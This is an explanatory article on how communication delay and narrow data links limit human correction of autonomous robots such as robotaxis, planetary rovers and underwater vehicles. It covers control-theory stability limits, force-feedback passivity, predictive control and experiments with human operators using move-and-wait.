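# Human correction of autonomous robots under communication delay

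## How delay and narrow links limit human correction

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses at least some of its own movements. Rovers on Mars, survey vehicles on the seabed and driverless taxis are examples, and all of them make mistakes. A correction is any human input meant to change what such a robot is doing or about to do, such as a stop command, a new route or the answer to a question the robot has sent.

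The person correcting a robot is usually somewhere else. *Telerobotics*, by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, traces remote operation to the 1940s and 1950s, when Raymond Goertz built manipulators that let people handle radioactive material from behind shielded walls. Some of his machines used gears and cables to make the gripper move together with the operator's handle. Over longer distances the two no longer moved together, and by the early 1960s researchers had begun to study what happens when the operator sees the robot's movement late. The most important properties of the communication link are how long a message takes to arrive and how much data the link can carry.

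### When a correction comes too late

One-way delay is the time a message takes to travel from robot to human or from human to robot, and it can differ by direction. Round-trip delay is the sum of the two. It excludes the time the human takes to look and decide. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey opened an inquiry into seven driverless-vehicle companies. The resulting report from his office, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, lists the delays reported by Motional, a robotaxi developer, as 300 milliseconds (ms) from car to operator and 80 ms back, for a round trip of 380 ms.

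A correction has to arrive while there is still something to correct. Let W be the warning time, which runs from the moment the hazard first shows in the robot's data to the last moment before harm. A correction can then help only if

W > d₁ + h + d₂ + a

where d₁ is the delay to the human, h the human's decision time, d₂ the delay back, and a the time the robot needs to act on the reply.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports median one-way delays of 150 ms for the robotaxi company's assistance centres in the United States and 250 ms for those abroad. With a delay of 250 ms each way and a person who takes an assumed 2 seconds to decide, the reply takes effect 2.5 seconds after the camera captured the scene. A car moving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) travels 25 m in that time, and needs another 10 m to stop if it brakes at an assumed 5 m/s². A remote human could therefore help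 with an obstacle that comes into view 50 m ahead, but the car would have to respond on its own to a child who steps out 15 m ahead.

The robot travels 20 of those 25 metres while the operator is thinking. Cutting the link delay from 250 ms to 150 ms would save only 2 m.

A reply can also arrive in time but be wrong. When it takes effect, the picture it is based on is d₁ + h + d₂ old, and a cyclist who was not in that picture may now be in the lane. Longer warning does not solve this problem. Either the scene must stay the same, or the robot must check the reply against its current sensor data.

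### Where the delay comes from

On Earth, distance causes only part of the delay. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which surgeons in China operated through robots 1,000 to 2,800 km away, with a mean round-trip network delay between 20.1 and 47.5 ms. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier trial that also timed the equipment at the two ends. The network took 38 ms on average, coding and decoding the video took 20 ms, and displaying it took 21 ms, so about half of the total delay was unrelated to distance. Longer routes do increase the delay. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports an average delay of 164 ms for surgeons working between Asia and the Middle East, over a round trip of 28,000 km. Light in a vacuum would take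 93 ms to travel that distance.

The communication delay for a robot in orbit can depend heavily on the signal's route. Niemeyer and colleagues describe two German experiments. ROKVISS, a robot arm outside the International Space Station, had a direct link to its ground station and a delay of about 20 ms. ROTEX, which flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, had a round-trip delay of 6 to 7 seconds. Altitude cannot explain so large a difference. *Mixed-Initiative Dynamic Autonomy Through Variable Levels of Immersion and Control (MIDA-VIC)*, by Jetter, Raule and colleagues, gives a few hundred milliseconds as a typical delay for low Earth orbit.

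A radio signal takes at least 2.56 seconds to travel to the Moon and back (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026, *Every Move You Make*). NASA designed its lunar rover VIPER for a round trip of about 6 to 10 seconds (Mirmalek, Lim and colleagues, 2025, *Lunar science real-time operations and mission systems integration definitions and practices*). More than half of that delay comes from relaying and processing the signal.

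For Mars, distance causes most of the delay. *IP in Deep Space* (Blanchet, Eddy and Eubanks, 2026) puts the one-way delay at 4 to 24 minutes, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, so a round trip takes 8 to 48 minutes. NASA's description of VIPER gives a lower figure of 10 to 20 minutes between sending a command to Mars and seeing the result, which can be right only when the planet is fairly near. At the average distance of 225 million km, light alone takes 12.5 minutes each way, or 25 minutes for the round trip.

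Even a slow rover can move many metres before a correction from Earth arrives. On 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance covered 246 m in two and a half hours, an average of under 3 cm per second, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from JPL, the laboratory that operates the rover. At that pace, the rover would travel 13 m during the shortest signal round trip between Earth and Mars and 79 m during the longest, not counting the time people on Earth need to decide what to do.

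Underwater robots also face long delays, though over much shorter distances, because radio hardly penetrates the sea and long-range links have to use sound. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Khalil, Jehangir and colleagues, 2026) gives the one-way delay as distance divided by the speed of sound, which is about 1,500 m/s in water. A vehicle 5 km from its ship therefore has a round-trip delay of 6.7 seconds, about the same as a rover on the Moon.

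### Bandwidth and contact windows

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, creates a delay of its own. The last bit of a picture arrives only after all the others, so the delay to the human is really

d₁ = distance / signal speed + message size / bandwidth

Transmission time, the second term, adds little to the delay for short messages, but for pictures sent over a narrow link it is much larger than travel time, the first term. A 1-megabyte image holds 8 million bits, so an acoustic link of 10 kilobits per second (kbit/s) needs 800 seconds, or more than 13 minutes, to carry it. If the vehicle is 10 km away, the travel time of the sound adds less than 7 seconds. The video link in the trial by Tai and colleagues, at 12.8 megabits per second, would carry the same file in about 0.6 seconds.

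A rate of 10 kbit/s is ordinary underwater. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) lists about 10 kbit/s for distances of 5 to 100 km, about 20 kbit/s for 1 to 5 km, and at most 100 kbit/s within 1 km. Beyond 100 km the rate drops to 1 kbit/s or less, and the example image would take over two hours to send. A better modem can raise the rate only so far, because the usable frequencies depend on the range. Sound between 100 kHz and 1 MHz can carry more data, but engineers use it over tens of metres.

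The obvious remedy for a narrow link is to send less data. *How is sound used to transmit data underwater?*, on the Discovery of Sound in the Sea website, describes a seafloor crawler that sends a short acoustic signal when it finds an object. The operators wait for that signal before ordering one still photograph, which the crawler compresses before sending. Newer methods compress images much more. *AquaScope* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) passes images between ordinary mobile devices under water using generative image compression, in which a trained model rebuilds the picture at the receiving end. For robots that share sonar maps, *Above and Below* (2026) reports average traffic of only 0.95 to 3.38 kbit/s after onboard software selects the useful points and packs them into rectangles. That is well within the 62.5 kbit/s that off-the-shelf acoustic modems can reach.

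Compression can therefore shorten the 800-second transfer, and a picture compressed to a hundredth of its size would arrive in 8 seconds. But compression can make correction harder. Khalil and colleagues survey systems that transmit a label or short description instead of the image. They warn that such a message may lack details that matter later, and that a generated picture can look plausible and still be wrong. Suppose a vehicle mistakes a cable for a strand of kelp and reports "kelp, 90% confident". The operator receives the report quickly but has no way to see the error. The narrower the link, the more the operator has to rely on the robot's perception, which may itself be wrong.

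Sometimes operators have no link to a robot and must wait for the next contact window, a period when a link exists. That wait adds to the delay. Undersea links drop out when a vehicle moves out of modem range or something blocks the sound. For Mars, the longest regular gap occurs about every two years, when the Sun is almost in line with the planet as seen from Earth and disrupts radio signals for about two weeks. *Communications with Curiosity during solar conjunction*, a study of the 2019 event, describes how operators of NASA's Curiosity rover send no commands during that time and transmit a long-term plan weeks in advance.

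The table lists typical values. The robotaxi companies' average one-way delays range from 100 ms to about 300 ms. The robotaxi row shows double these delays, except for Motional, where it shows the sum of the delays in the two directions.

| Link | Round-trip delay | Data rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telesurgery on dedicated lines, 1,000–2,800 km | 20–48 ms | 60 Mbit/s per line | Wang and colleagues |
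| Robotaxi to assistance centre | about 0.2–0.5 s | varies with mobile coverage | Office of Senator Edward J. Markey |
| Satellite in low Earth orbit | a few hundred ms | varies with antenna and route | Jetter and colleagues |
| Undersea acoustic link | 1.3 s at 1 km, 13 s at 10 km | up to 100 kbit/s within 1 km, about 10 kbit/s at 5–100 km | delay: Khalil and colleagues; rate: *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* |
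| Moon | 2.56 s minimum, 6–10 s in practice | varies with antenna and route | Cardinaels and colleagues; Mirmalek and colleagues |
| Mars | 8–48 min | varies with antenna and distance | Blanchet and colleagues |

### What the human can still do

The delay largely determines which kind of control makes sense. Under direct control, the human continuously commands all of the robot's motion, as with a joystick. Shared control combines human commands with the robot's own decisions. Niemeyer and colleagues mention a proposal for heart surgery in which the instrument follows the heartbeat by itself, so the surgeon can work as if the heart were still. Under supervisory control, which William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced in 1967, the human sets goals and checks results, while the robot runs the fast control loops itself, measuring, comparing and adjusting without waiting for the human.

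Direct control is the first to fail as delay grows. ROKVISS had a delay of 20 ms, which let operators on the ground feel the forces on the arm. This was impossible for ROTEX, with its delay of 6 to 7 seconds. Cardinaels and colleagues place the transition between roughly two and ten seconds. In that range, direct control becomes fragile and many operators fall back on move-and-wait, making one movement and pausing for the delayed picture. VIPER was designed for a delay in that range, and its driver would send a new command every 2 to 8 m of travel.

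JPL says "joy-sticking" a rover on Mars is impossible. Planners usually mark out a route with points no more than 100 m apart, and the rover drives it on its own. They can choose how much to leave to the rover. Jetter and colleagues explain that Curiosity's operators could specify the rotation of each wheel, order a drive along an arc, or name a goal and let the rover find the path. Even wheel-by-wheel commands differ greatly from joystick control, because the operator sees none of the movement until it is over.

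Driverless vehicles use another arrangement, remote assistance, in which a distant human answers questions or gives advice while the vehicle controls its own motion. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a driverless Aurora truck asks for help when it meets, for example, an unusual road closure. A specialist suggests what to do, and the truck follows the suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Tesla's staff can also take control as a last resort, driving a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h), according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

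Markey's office and Waymo disagree about how much delay such assistance can tolerate. Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car in danger needs guidance, and points out that no research or federal standard has established a safe limit. Waymo replied, in a letter published together with Interiano's, that its assistants have no part in avoiding collisions, and that a request takes "a matter of seconds" from question to advice, including the agent's own time. On the timing condition, Waymo is right that 100 ms more or less changes little. But because advice takes seconds to arrive, the assistants can help with a blocked lane but not with sudden hazards.

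Waymo's assistants respond when a car requests help rather than watching the cars continuously. Their warning time therefore starts with the request, which may come well after the hazard was visible. If the car fails to recognise a problem, the request may never come.

Three questions follow. How much does delay hinder people trying to correct a robot? How well does the robot's own perception work where few labelled examples exist to train it, as on the seabed or on Mars? If no reply comes in time, what keeps the robot safe, and can it reach a fallback state, such as being parked, for a car, without help?

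## What control theory proves about feedback through a delay

The timing condition W > d₁ + h + d₂ + a applies to a single correction. Steering usually takes many small corrections in a feedback loop, where each correction responds to the result of earlier ones. A delay in the loop can make the error grow with every correction. Control theory, the mathematics of feedback, includes limits on how much delay a loop can tolerate.

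### Why late corrections overshoot

Suppose a rover has to follow a straight line, and let e be its distance from the line. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, moves the rover back at a speed proportional to the distance it sees. That distance is T seconds old, so

de/dt = −k · e(t − T)

The gain k sets how strongly the controller reacts. With k = 0.5 per second, an error of 1 m produces a correction of 0.5 m per second. The loop delay T is the round-trip delay plus the time to decide and act.

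Without delay, any positive gain brings the rover back to the line. With k = 1 per second and T = 2.56 s, the rover instead overshoots the line by more each time. That delay is the signal round trip to the Moon at its average distance, with no time added for the decision. A rover that has been sitting 1 m to the right of the line moves left at 1 m per second and crosses the line after one second, but the controller's latest picture still shows it 1 m to the right, so the controller keeps pushing it left. By the time the response to the first picture of movement takes effect, the rover is 1.56 m to the left. It reaches 2.1 m before turning back, then overshoots to 3.8 m on the right.

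A smaller gain prevents this. To find the border, look for an error that swings without growing or shrinking, e = cos(ωt). Its rate of change is the same wave, a quarter of a cycle later and multiplied by −ω. The equation therefore holds only if k = ω and T is a quarter of a cycle, which makes kT equal to π/2. The swings die out only below that value:

kT < π/2 ≈ 1.57

For the Moon, the gain has to stay below about 0.61 per second. For Mars, the limit falls from 0.0033 per second when the round trip takes 8 minutes to 0.00055 per second when it takes 48, so the controller can remove only a tiny fraction of the error each second.

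Just below the limit, the rover still weaves across the line for a long time. It returns without weaving only if kT is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. In this equation, the error also dies away fastest at exactly that value, shrinking in the long run by a factor of about 2.7 per loop delay. A longer delay therefore slows even the fastest possible correction.

Move-and-wait avoids the stability limit, because each movement ends before the operator looks again. A rover 1 m off the line then needs one correction of 1 m, however long the delay. But the strategy works only if the rover stays where it is while the operator waits.

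### Robots that fall while the controller waits

In some robots, small errors grow unless they are corrected. A two-legged robot that leans slightly will lean further, and near the upright position its lean grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. In the simplest model, an uncorrected error x follows dx/dt = px, where p is the growth rate. The controller's gain must exceed p to outpace this growth, but the delay T still limits how high the gain can go. If the correction is simply proportional to the measured error, both requirements can hold only when pT < 1.

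*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) analyzes a person balancing a stick on one hand. For a light stick, p is about √(g/l), where g is gravitational acceleration and l is two-thirds of the stick's length. A short stick falls faster than a long one and is harder to balance, as anyone can check with an extendable pointer.

Their theorem concerns small errors in what the balancer sees. Whatever linear controller does the balancing, there is some frequency at which it amplifies these errors by at least

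e^(pT)

For a stick 1.5 m long, p is 3.1 per second. Leong and Doyle take 0.3 s as a typical human delay, which gives an amplification of at least 2.6. With the Moon's delay of 2.56 s, the minimum is about 3,000, so a measurement error of 1 mm could swing the stick by 3 m. A better controller can't remove the problem, because suppressing errors at one frequency amplifies them more at others. Leong and Doyle compare this to a waterbed, which bulges in one place when someone presses on another.

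The minimum amplification also depends on what the controller measures. At a delay of 0.3 s, it rises from 2.6 to 15 if the person watches a point 0.5 m above the hand instead of 1 m, because the lower point can appear nearly still while the stick swings. A badly placed camera can therefore impair control more than a slow link.

More elaborate controllers can tolerate longer delays than pT < 1 allows, but they also have a limit. In *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay*, Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2019) study the longest delay a single linear controller can handle if it must also work for every shorter delay. That delay is at most 2π/|p|, where p is the growth rate of the fastest-growing error, or about 2 seconds for the 1.5 m stick. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only in special cases, so Ringh and colleagues compute delays that a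 controller can certainly tolerate.

Ringh and colleagues also point out that controllers outside this linear class can stabilise a system for any delay chosen in advance, but this is of little practical use when p is large. If a gust tips the stick, the tilt grows by a factor of e^(pT) before any response can reach it, because no controller can react to a gust before detecting it.

Humanoid robots face the same limit. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023) treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum and gives the critical delay as a constant times √(z/g), where z is the height of the robot's centre of mass. For a height of 0.8 m, the square root is 0.29 s. A person's reaction time is about that long, even over a link with no delay.

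A robot that is stable by itself has no maximum delay of this kind, because it stays stable even when the controller does nothing. People on Earth can operate a six-wheeled rover on Mars because it can stop and stand for an hour without falling over.

### Force feedback and the energy it creates

Many remote arms let the operator feel what the arm touches. The operator moves a handle, the arm copies the movement, and motors in the handle reproduce the contact force. Delay makes this form of direct control especially hard because the link can feed energy into the operator's hand.

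Imagine that the remote gripper holds a spring, and the operator moves the handle back and forth. While the operator compresses the spring, the force on the handle comes from an earlier moment, when the compression was smaller, so the push feels too easy. On the way back, the delayed force comes from a deeper position and pushes the handle out too hard. The operator gets more energy back than they put in, and the motors supply the difference. For a spring of stiffness K, a movement of amplitude A and angular frequency ω, the surplus per cycle is

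πKA² · sin(ωT)

as long as T is less than half a cycle. Take a spring of 500 newtons per metre, a movement of 1 cm to each side once per second, and a round-trip delay of 50 ms. The surplus is about 0.05 joules per cycle, almost twice the energy the spring holds at its deepest point. Unless friction or the operator's arm absorbs the surplus, the handle starts to shake and the shaking grows.

Engineers prevent this using passivity. A passive system never gives out more energy than it has received and stored. Niemeyer and colleagues explain that joining two passive systems gives another passive system, and that a feedback loop between them is stable. An engineer can therefore guarantee stability without a model of the object the arm will touch, provided that the object is passive too.

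Robert Anderson and Mark Spong traced the instability to the link in 1989, as Munir and Book recount in *Wave-Based Teleoperation with Prediction* (2001). A link that transmits velocity one way and force the other is not passive when it has a delay, meaning that it can create energy. Anderson and Spong borrowed a remedy from scattering theory, which describes electrical signals that travel along a cable and arrive late without creating energy. In this theory, a link is passive as long as the returning wave carries no more energy than the outgoing one. A constant delay changes when the wave returns but adds no energy to it.

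In the early 1990s, Günter Niemeyer and Jean-Jacques Slotine put the same idea into mechanical terms, and Niemeyer (1996), in *Using wave variables in time delayed force reflecting teleoperation*, made it the subject of his doctoral thesis. Instead of velocity ẋ and force F, the two ends exchange the wave variables

u = (bẋ + F) / √(2b)  and  v = (bẋ − F) / √(2b)

where u travels to the robot, v travels back, and b is a constant that the engineer chooses. Multiplying out gives

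ẋF = ½u² − ½v²

The left side is the mechanical power entering the link. The right side is the power in the outgoing wave minus the power in the returning wave. The link stores energy in transit and releases it later, so it cannot create energy, however long the delay is, as long as the delay is constant.

This guarantee limits what the operator can feel through the handle. Until the first returning wave arrives, v is zero, so F = bẋ. For one full round trip, the handle resists in proportion to its speed, whether the distant gripper has hit a wall or is moving through empty space. According to Niemeyer and colleagues, a large b conveys contact forces strongly but makes free movement feel heavy, while a small b makes movement easy but contacts faint.

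Waves can also bounce back and forth between the two ends. Munir and Book simulated an industrial robot arm with a delay of 0.5 seconds each way. The operator moved the handle for 10 seconds and stopped, but the arm circled its target for almost 20 more seconds. The system stayed stable, as the theory guarantees, but it was still poor to work with.

Extra damping is a simpler alternative. If both ends track each other's position through a virtual spring of stiffness K, Niemeyer and colleagues' condition for passivity under constant delay is that the added damping must exceed K times half the round-trip delay. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and the 20 ms delay of ROKVISS, the arm on the space station, moving the handle at 10 cm per second would take at least 0.5 newtons of extra force. A 1-second delay would raise that to 25 newtons, and ROTEX's 6-second delay would raise it to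 150 newtons, roughly the weight of a 15 kg load.

On real links, the delay varies and some messages never arrive, so newer methods keep accounts of energy. In one design that Niemeyer and colleagues describe, the two ends send each other "energy packets", and a controller may apply a force only if it has enough energy in its account. A lost packet then only removes energy from the system, as friction would.

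### Predicting the present

If the controller had an accurate model of the robot, it could calculate where the robot is now instead of waiting for the delayed report. Otto Smith proposed such a controller in 1957. The Smith predictor sends every command both to the robot and to a model without the delay. It then acts on

ŷ(t) + [y(t − T) − ŷ(t − T)]

where y is the robot's real position and ŷ the model's. If the model is exact, the bracket is zero and the controller acts on the present position. The limit kT < π/2 disappears, and the gain can be as high as the engineer likes. The result of each command still arrives late, but the loop no longer swings. A predictive display applies the same principle for a human operator, by drawing the calculated position on a screen.

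If the predictor's model is inexact, its error limits the gain, as the delay did without a predictor. Suppose the engineer of the lunar rover's loop has misjudged the delay by 0.2 s, or 8%. The equation shows that the loop is certain to be stable for gains below 5 per second, which is still far better than the limit of 0.61 without a predictor. At a gain of 20, the swings grow again.

Events that the model leaves out cause a different failure. If the rover slides sideways on a slope at 1 cm per second and the model doesn't include the slope, the calculated position is always off by the distance the rover slid during the latest delay, which is 2.6 cm for a delay of 2.56 s and 4.8 m for the shortest Mars round trip. The basic Smith predictor fails for a robot that is unstable by itself, because any small difference between the robot and the model grows until the prediction is useless.

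Munir and Book list similar problems for remote arms. The model may start from a different position than the arm, or drift away from it on contact. Their predictor estimates the arm's true state from the delayed signal, then calculates forward from there, so old mismatches do not accumulate. A separate regulator limits the energy of the predicted wave, which keeps the link passive even when the prediction is wrong. In their simulation, this version brought the arm to rest within 3 seconds instead of almost 20. Forces from the surroundings would still make the predictor less effective, because the delayed data cannot include a contact that has just happened.

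### How much data a loop needs

A separate theorem covers the limit set by a link's bandwidth rather than its delay. Suppose an error doubles every time step, and the controller knows the robot's position to within 8 cm. One step later, the uncertainty is 16 cm. A one-bit message, "left half" or "right half", reduces it to 8 cm again. With less than one bit per step, the uncertainty grows without limit, whatever controller is used.

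The data-rate theorem extends this to systems with several errors that grow at different rates. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the factors by which they grow per step. Stabilising the system requires

bits per step > sum of log₂|λᵢ|, over all factors with |λᵢ| > 1

Errors that shrink by themselves need no bits, so a robot whose errors are multiplied by 2, 1.5 and 0.9 at each step needs more than 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) extends the analysis to robots whose growth factors engineers know only roughly, and presents a way of rounding measurements that reduces the data they need. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports that the same sum applies to holding a nonlinear system at a balance point, once linear approximations replace the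 equations around that point.

Balancing the 1.5 m stick requires only about 4.5 bits per second. An acoustic link of 10 kbit/s carries more than 2,000 times as much, but over 10 km its round-trip delay of 13 seconds rules out balancing anything like a stick. For fast, unstable robots, delay is usually the tighter limit. Bandwidth matters more for the pictures people need to understand a scene, which the theorem does not cover.

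The minimum also assumes that every bit arrives correctly. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* examines noisy links, where a receiver has to wait for more data before a message is reliable enough to use. The robot's error keeps growing during that wait, so the data must become reliable quickly as well as arrive at a high enough average rate. On many noisy links, the chance of a large deviation falls only slowly with its size, even at best, so a robot that stays close to its target nearly all the time may still, on rare occasions, stray very far.

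### Moving the fast loop onto the robot

All these limits depend on the delay within a loop, so engineers can change them by choosing which loops cross the link. *Enabling Remote Whole-Body Control with 5G Edge Computing* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea in simulation. A humanoid recalculates its joint movements 500 to 1,000 times per second, and a computer fast enough for that adds weight and drains the battery. Zhu and colleagues wanted to move most of this computation to a nearby server over a 5G link.

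Each calculation finds the joint accelerations and contact forces that best keep the robot on its planned motion without letting its feet slip. Zhu and colleagues observed that the solution is a large matrix multiplied by a list of numbers containing the latest errors in position and speed. The matrix takes most of the computing time, but it changes slowly because it depends mainly on the robot's posture and on which feet touch the ground. The list changes quickly and takes little time to compute. In their design, the server calculates the matrix, and the robot calculates the list and multiplies the two. If the link stalls, the robot keeps using the last matrix it received with fresh errors.

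They compared this split with a fully remote controller on Romeo, a simulated humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom. In the balancing test, they also pushed the robot with a force of 100 newtons. In further tests, the delay varied as moving obstacles blocked the radio signal. These tests were set in a factory, with rare delays of up to 389 ms, and in a burning building, with frequent delays of up to 91 ms.

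| Simulated test | Fully remote control | Split control |
|---|---|---|
| Longest constant delay while balancing | 40 ms | 90 ms |
| Longest constant delay while walking | 3 ms | 25 ms |
| Walks completed in the factory | 0% | 85% |
| Walks completed in the burning building | 0% | 100% |

The factory was harder even though its delays were rarer, so a link's average delay is a poor predictor of whether a robot will fall. Walking is harder than balancing because the matrix changes abruptly whenever a foot lands or lifts. In the walking tests with varying delay, the robot therefore also ran the full calculation on board every 5 ms for a tenth of a second around each planned step. This requires knowing when the foot will land, and Zhu and colleagues leave unexpected contacts, such as a stumble, to later research.

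Even 90 ms is far too short for a human to reply. The experiment supports the principle that feedback about errors should be processed on the robot, and newer humanoids take this further. In *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) describe robots that interpret scenes and instructions about 10 times per second, generate movements 120 to 200 times per second and control individual joints about 1,000 times per second. They conclude that planning can run on a distant server but balance has to be controlled on board.

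Once the robot balances itself, the operator sends goals instead of balance commands, and supervisory control depends on this. A late goal may waste time or send the robot to the wrong place, but the delay can no longer make it fall. The limit kT < π/2 still applies if the operator keeps adjusting the goal in response to delayed images, but a goal such as "go to that rock" needs few adjustments.

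### Learning to act when the delay varies

The methods described so far require engineers to write down equations for the robot. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Standard versions assume that the program receives the current state and that its actions take effect immediately. A common fix is to hold back every action until the longest possible delay has passed. This makes the timing of each action predictable, but every action is delayed by the maximum, even when the link is fast.

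*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026) replaces the single action with an action packet, a table of possible actions. Each row is for a different arrival time. If the packet arrives three steps after the observation it was based on, the robot uses the third row. The columns hold the actions for the following steps, in case no newer packet arrives. The remote program doesn't need the delay in advance, because a small unit on the robot measures it and chooses the row.

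To fill in the table, the program estimates what state the robot will be in when each row applies. It assumes that earlier packets had the same delay and feeds the actions they would have triggered into a model of the robot's motion. This is close to the Smith predictor's method, except that the program learns the model from experience.

Wikman and colleagues tested action packets on five simulated bodies, using artificial delays and delays recorded on WiFi networks in a university library and an office. With the library delays, action packets scored 5,606 on the humanoid task, against 2,867 for the best existing method in the main comparison. That comparison somewhat favors action packets, because the methods built for a fixed delay had to assume the longest one. When Wikman and colleagues also let those methods assume shorter delays, action packets came first in 15 of 25 tests. Action packets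 still have an advantage, but it is smaller than the main results suggest, and no proof guarantees that the learning will settle on a good solution.

Action packets also need far more bandwidth. In the most demanding test, each packet held 32 rows and 32 columns, with 17 numbers per action, and the program sent one every 15 ms. That takes about 37 megabits per second, roughly a thousand times the rate for single actions. WiFi can carry it, but an acoustic link of 10 kbit/s would take almost a minute to send one packet. Wikman and colleagues suggest sending only the rows for delays that are likely to occur. Only two delays occurred in that test, so two rows would have been enough.

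### What the equations leave out

The theorems describe simplified robots. Most assume linear equations, which describe small errors around a planned motion better than a skid or a fall. The guarantee for wave variables requires a constant delay. Arguments based on passivity also require passive surroundings, which Niemeyer and colleagues explain means that nothing the arm touches may contain an active motor. This allows contact with a rock but not with a ship's propeller or another vehicle.

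The equations represent people even more simply. Studies of force feedback usually model the operator's arm as a mass with a spring and a damper. Niemeyer and colleagues justify this by experience rather than proof, since people seem to handle all passive systems stably. Leong and Doyle reduce the person to a fixed delay of 0.3 s and some noise. *Complexity of human response delay in intermittent control* (2018) instead treats people as acting at intervals rather than continuously. It describes an experiment that measured people's response delay as they used a computer mouse to balance a stick on a screen. If that delay changes from moment to moment, no single value of T describes a human operator.

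The theorems don't cover human judgement. They all start with a known error, such as the distance from a line, but people who correct a robot often have to decide whether the line itself is right. A control loop can be stable while it holds a rover on a course into soft sand, and neither gain nor data rate measures how well a person notices the sand in a picture.

The theorems are therefore more reliable as limits than as guarantees. A delay that is too long for an ideal controller is also too long for a tired operator with a blurred picture, but a loop that is stable in theory may still fail under conditions its equations leave out. The limits on unstable robots, however, apply to unforeseen disturbances. An operator who sees a rock 50 m ahead can send a detour before there is any error to correct.

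## Experiments with human operators under delay

When the delay is long, people usually make a move and then wait to see its result, whereas control theory describes a controller that keeps reacting to outdated feedback. Experiments since the 1960s have measured how much longer tasks take this way, how much delay people tolerate before their work suffers, and which displays help.

### Move-and-wait

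McCandlish (1966) recalls in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* that engineers once thought delay would make it impossible to handle objects remotely. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*. Their remote hand could move in two directions and close its fingers. People used it to grasp a small block with a delay of 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. The delay slowed them down, but they could still do the task.

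Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most operators adopted move-and-wait without being told to. The strategy makes the total time predictable. In its simplest form, the prediction is

t = t₀ + N(r + D)

where t is the completion time with delay, t₀ the time the same task takes without delay, N the number of times the operator has to stop and wait, r the operator's reaction time and D the round-trip delay. Sheridan and Ferrell set r at 0.2 seconds. Ferrell could obtain both t₀ and N from trials without delay, by timing the task and counting the separate movements it needed. He could then predict how long it would take over a slow link.

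Suppose a task takes 5 seconds without delay and needs four waits, each 0.2 seconds longer than the delay. With a delay of 1 second, the task takes 5 + 4 × 1.2 = 9.8 seconds, and with 3.2 seconds it takes 18.6. NASA designed its lunar rover VIPER for a delay of 6 to 10 seconds, at which the task would take 30 to 46 seconds. On Mars it would take 32 minutes when the planet is closest to Earth and more than three hours when it is farthest away.

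The number of waits depends on how difficult the task is. Ferrell measured difficulty as the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to move to the error allowed at the end. By this measure, halving the allowed error adds as much difficulty as doubling the distance. In one dimension, the number of movements his operators needed matched a simple statistical model based on this measure.

The formula assumes that the task will wait. In tracking, the operator follows a moving target and falls behind during every pause.

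### Precise work suffers most

Ferrell's hand was much simpler than the manipulators that engineers used. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that could move and turn in every direction, much like a human arm. The operators watched through a television camera. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running video tape from one recorder to another. The tape moved at 7.5 inches per second, and the playback head was 26.25 inches from the recording head.

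Three students practised for four and a half hours each and then completed 360 trials, half of them with the delay. They stacked one block on another, moved a peg from one hole to another, and placed a plate with a hole in it over an upright peg. Each task had an easy and a hard version. The blocks were 38 mm or 13 mm wide, and the holes were 25 mm or 16 mm across for a peg of just under 13 mm.

All three students used move-and-wait, although nobody had told them about it. With the 3.5-second delay, the tasks took roughly ten times as long as without it. Black points out that this factor applies only to that delay. If the number of waits stayed the same, a 7-second delay would make the tasks take about 18 times as long as with no delay.

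The average completion time rose linearly with the average number of waits, as Ferrell had found with his simpler hand. Each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds. Times varied a lot between attempts at the same task, partly because the operators needed more waits on some attempts than on others.

Black divided every task into getting the object, carrying it and positioning it. The delay increased the share of total time spent positioning and reduced the share spent carrying. The students covered long distances in a few large movements with little regard for precision, but lining up an object took many small movements with a wait after each.

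In the plate task, the size of the hole made no clear difference without delay, but with the delay the smaller hole took significantly longer. In the peg task, the size of the hole mattered clearly without delay and less clearly with it. Black suspected that the flat television picture was the cause. The students often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it, whatever the hole's size. Without delay, they had learned to judge depth by moving the object quickly back and forth until it looked right, but the delay made this impossible.

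Waiting was difficult because the arm copied the operator's hand. The operator had to hold that hand still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even breathing could move the arm off its target. Black recommended a brake to lock the controls during the wait. The arm also gave no force feedback, so students sometimes pressed the gripper against the table without noticing and wasted several rounds of moving and waiting before they found out why the gripper would not slide sideways.

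These times cover only successful attempts. When a student made an error that changed the task, such as knocking the objects out of place, Black stopped the trial and repeated it later. The experiment therefore measures how much delay slows people, but not how often it causes mistakes they cannot undo.

### Delays of less than a second

Most links on Earth have delays too short for move-and-wait. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, an operator keeps steering but drives more slowly or follows the path less accurately.

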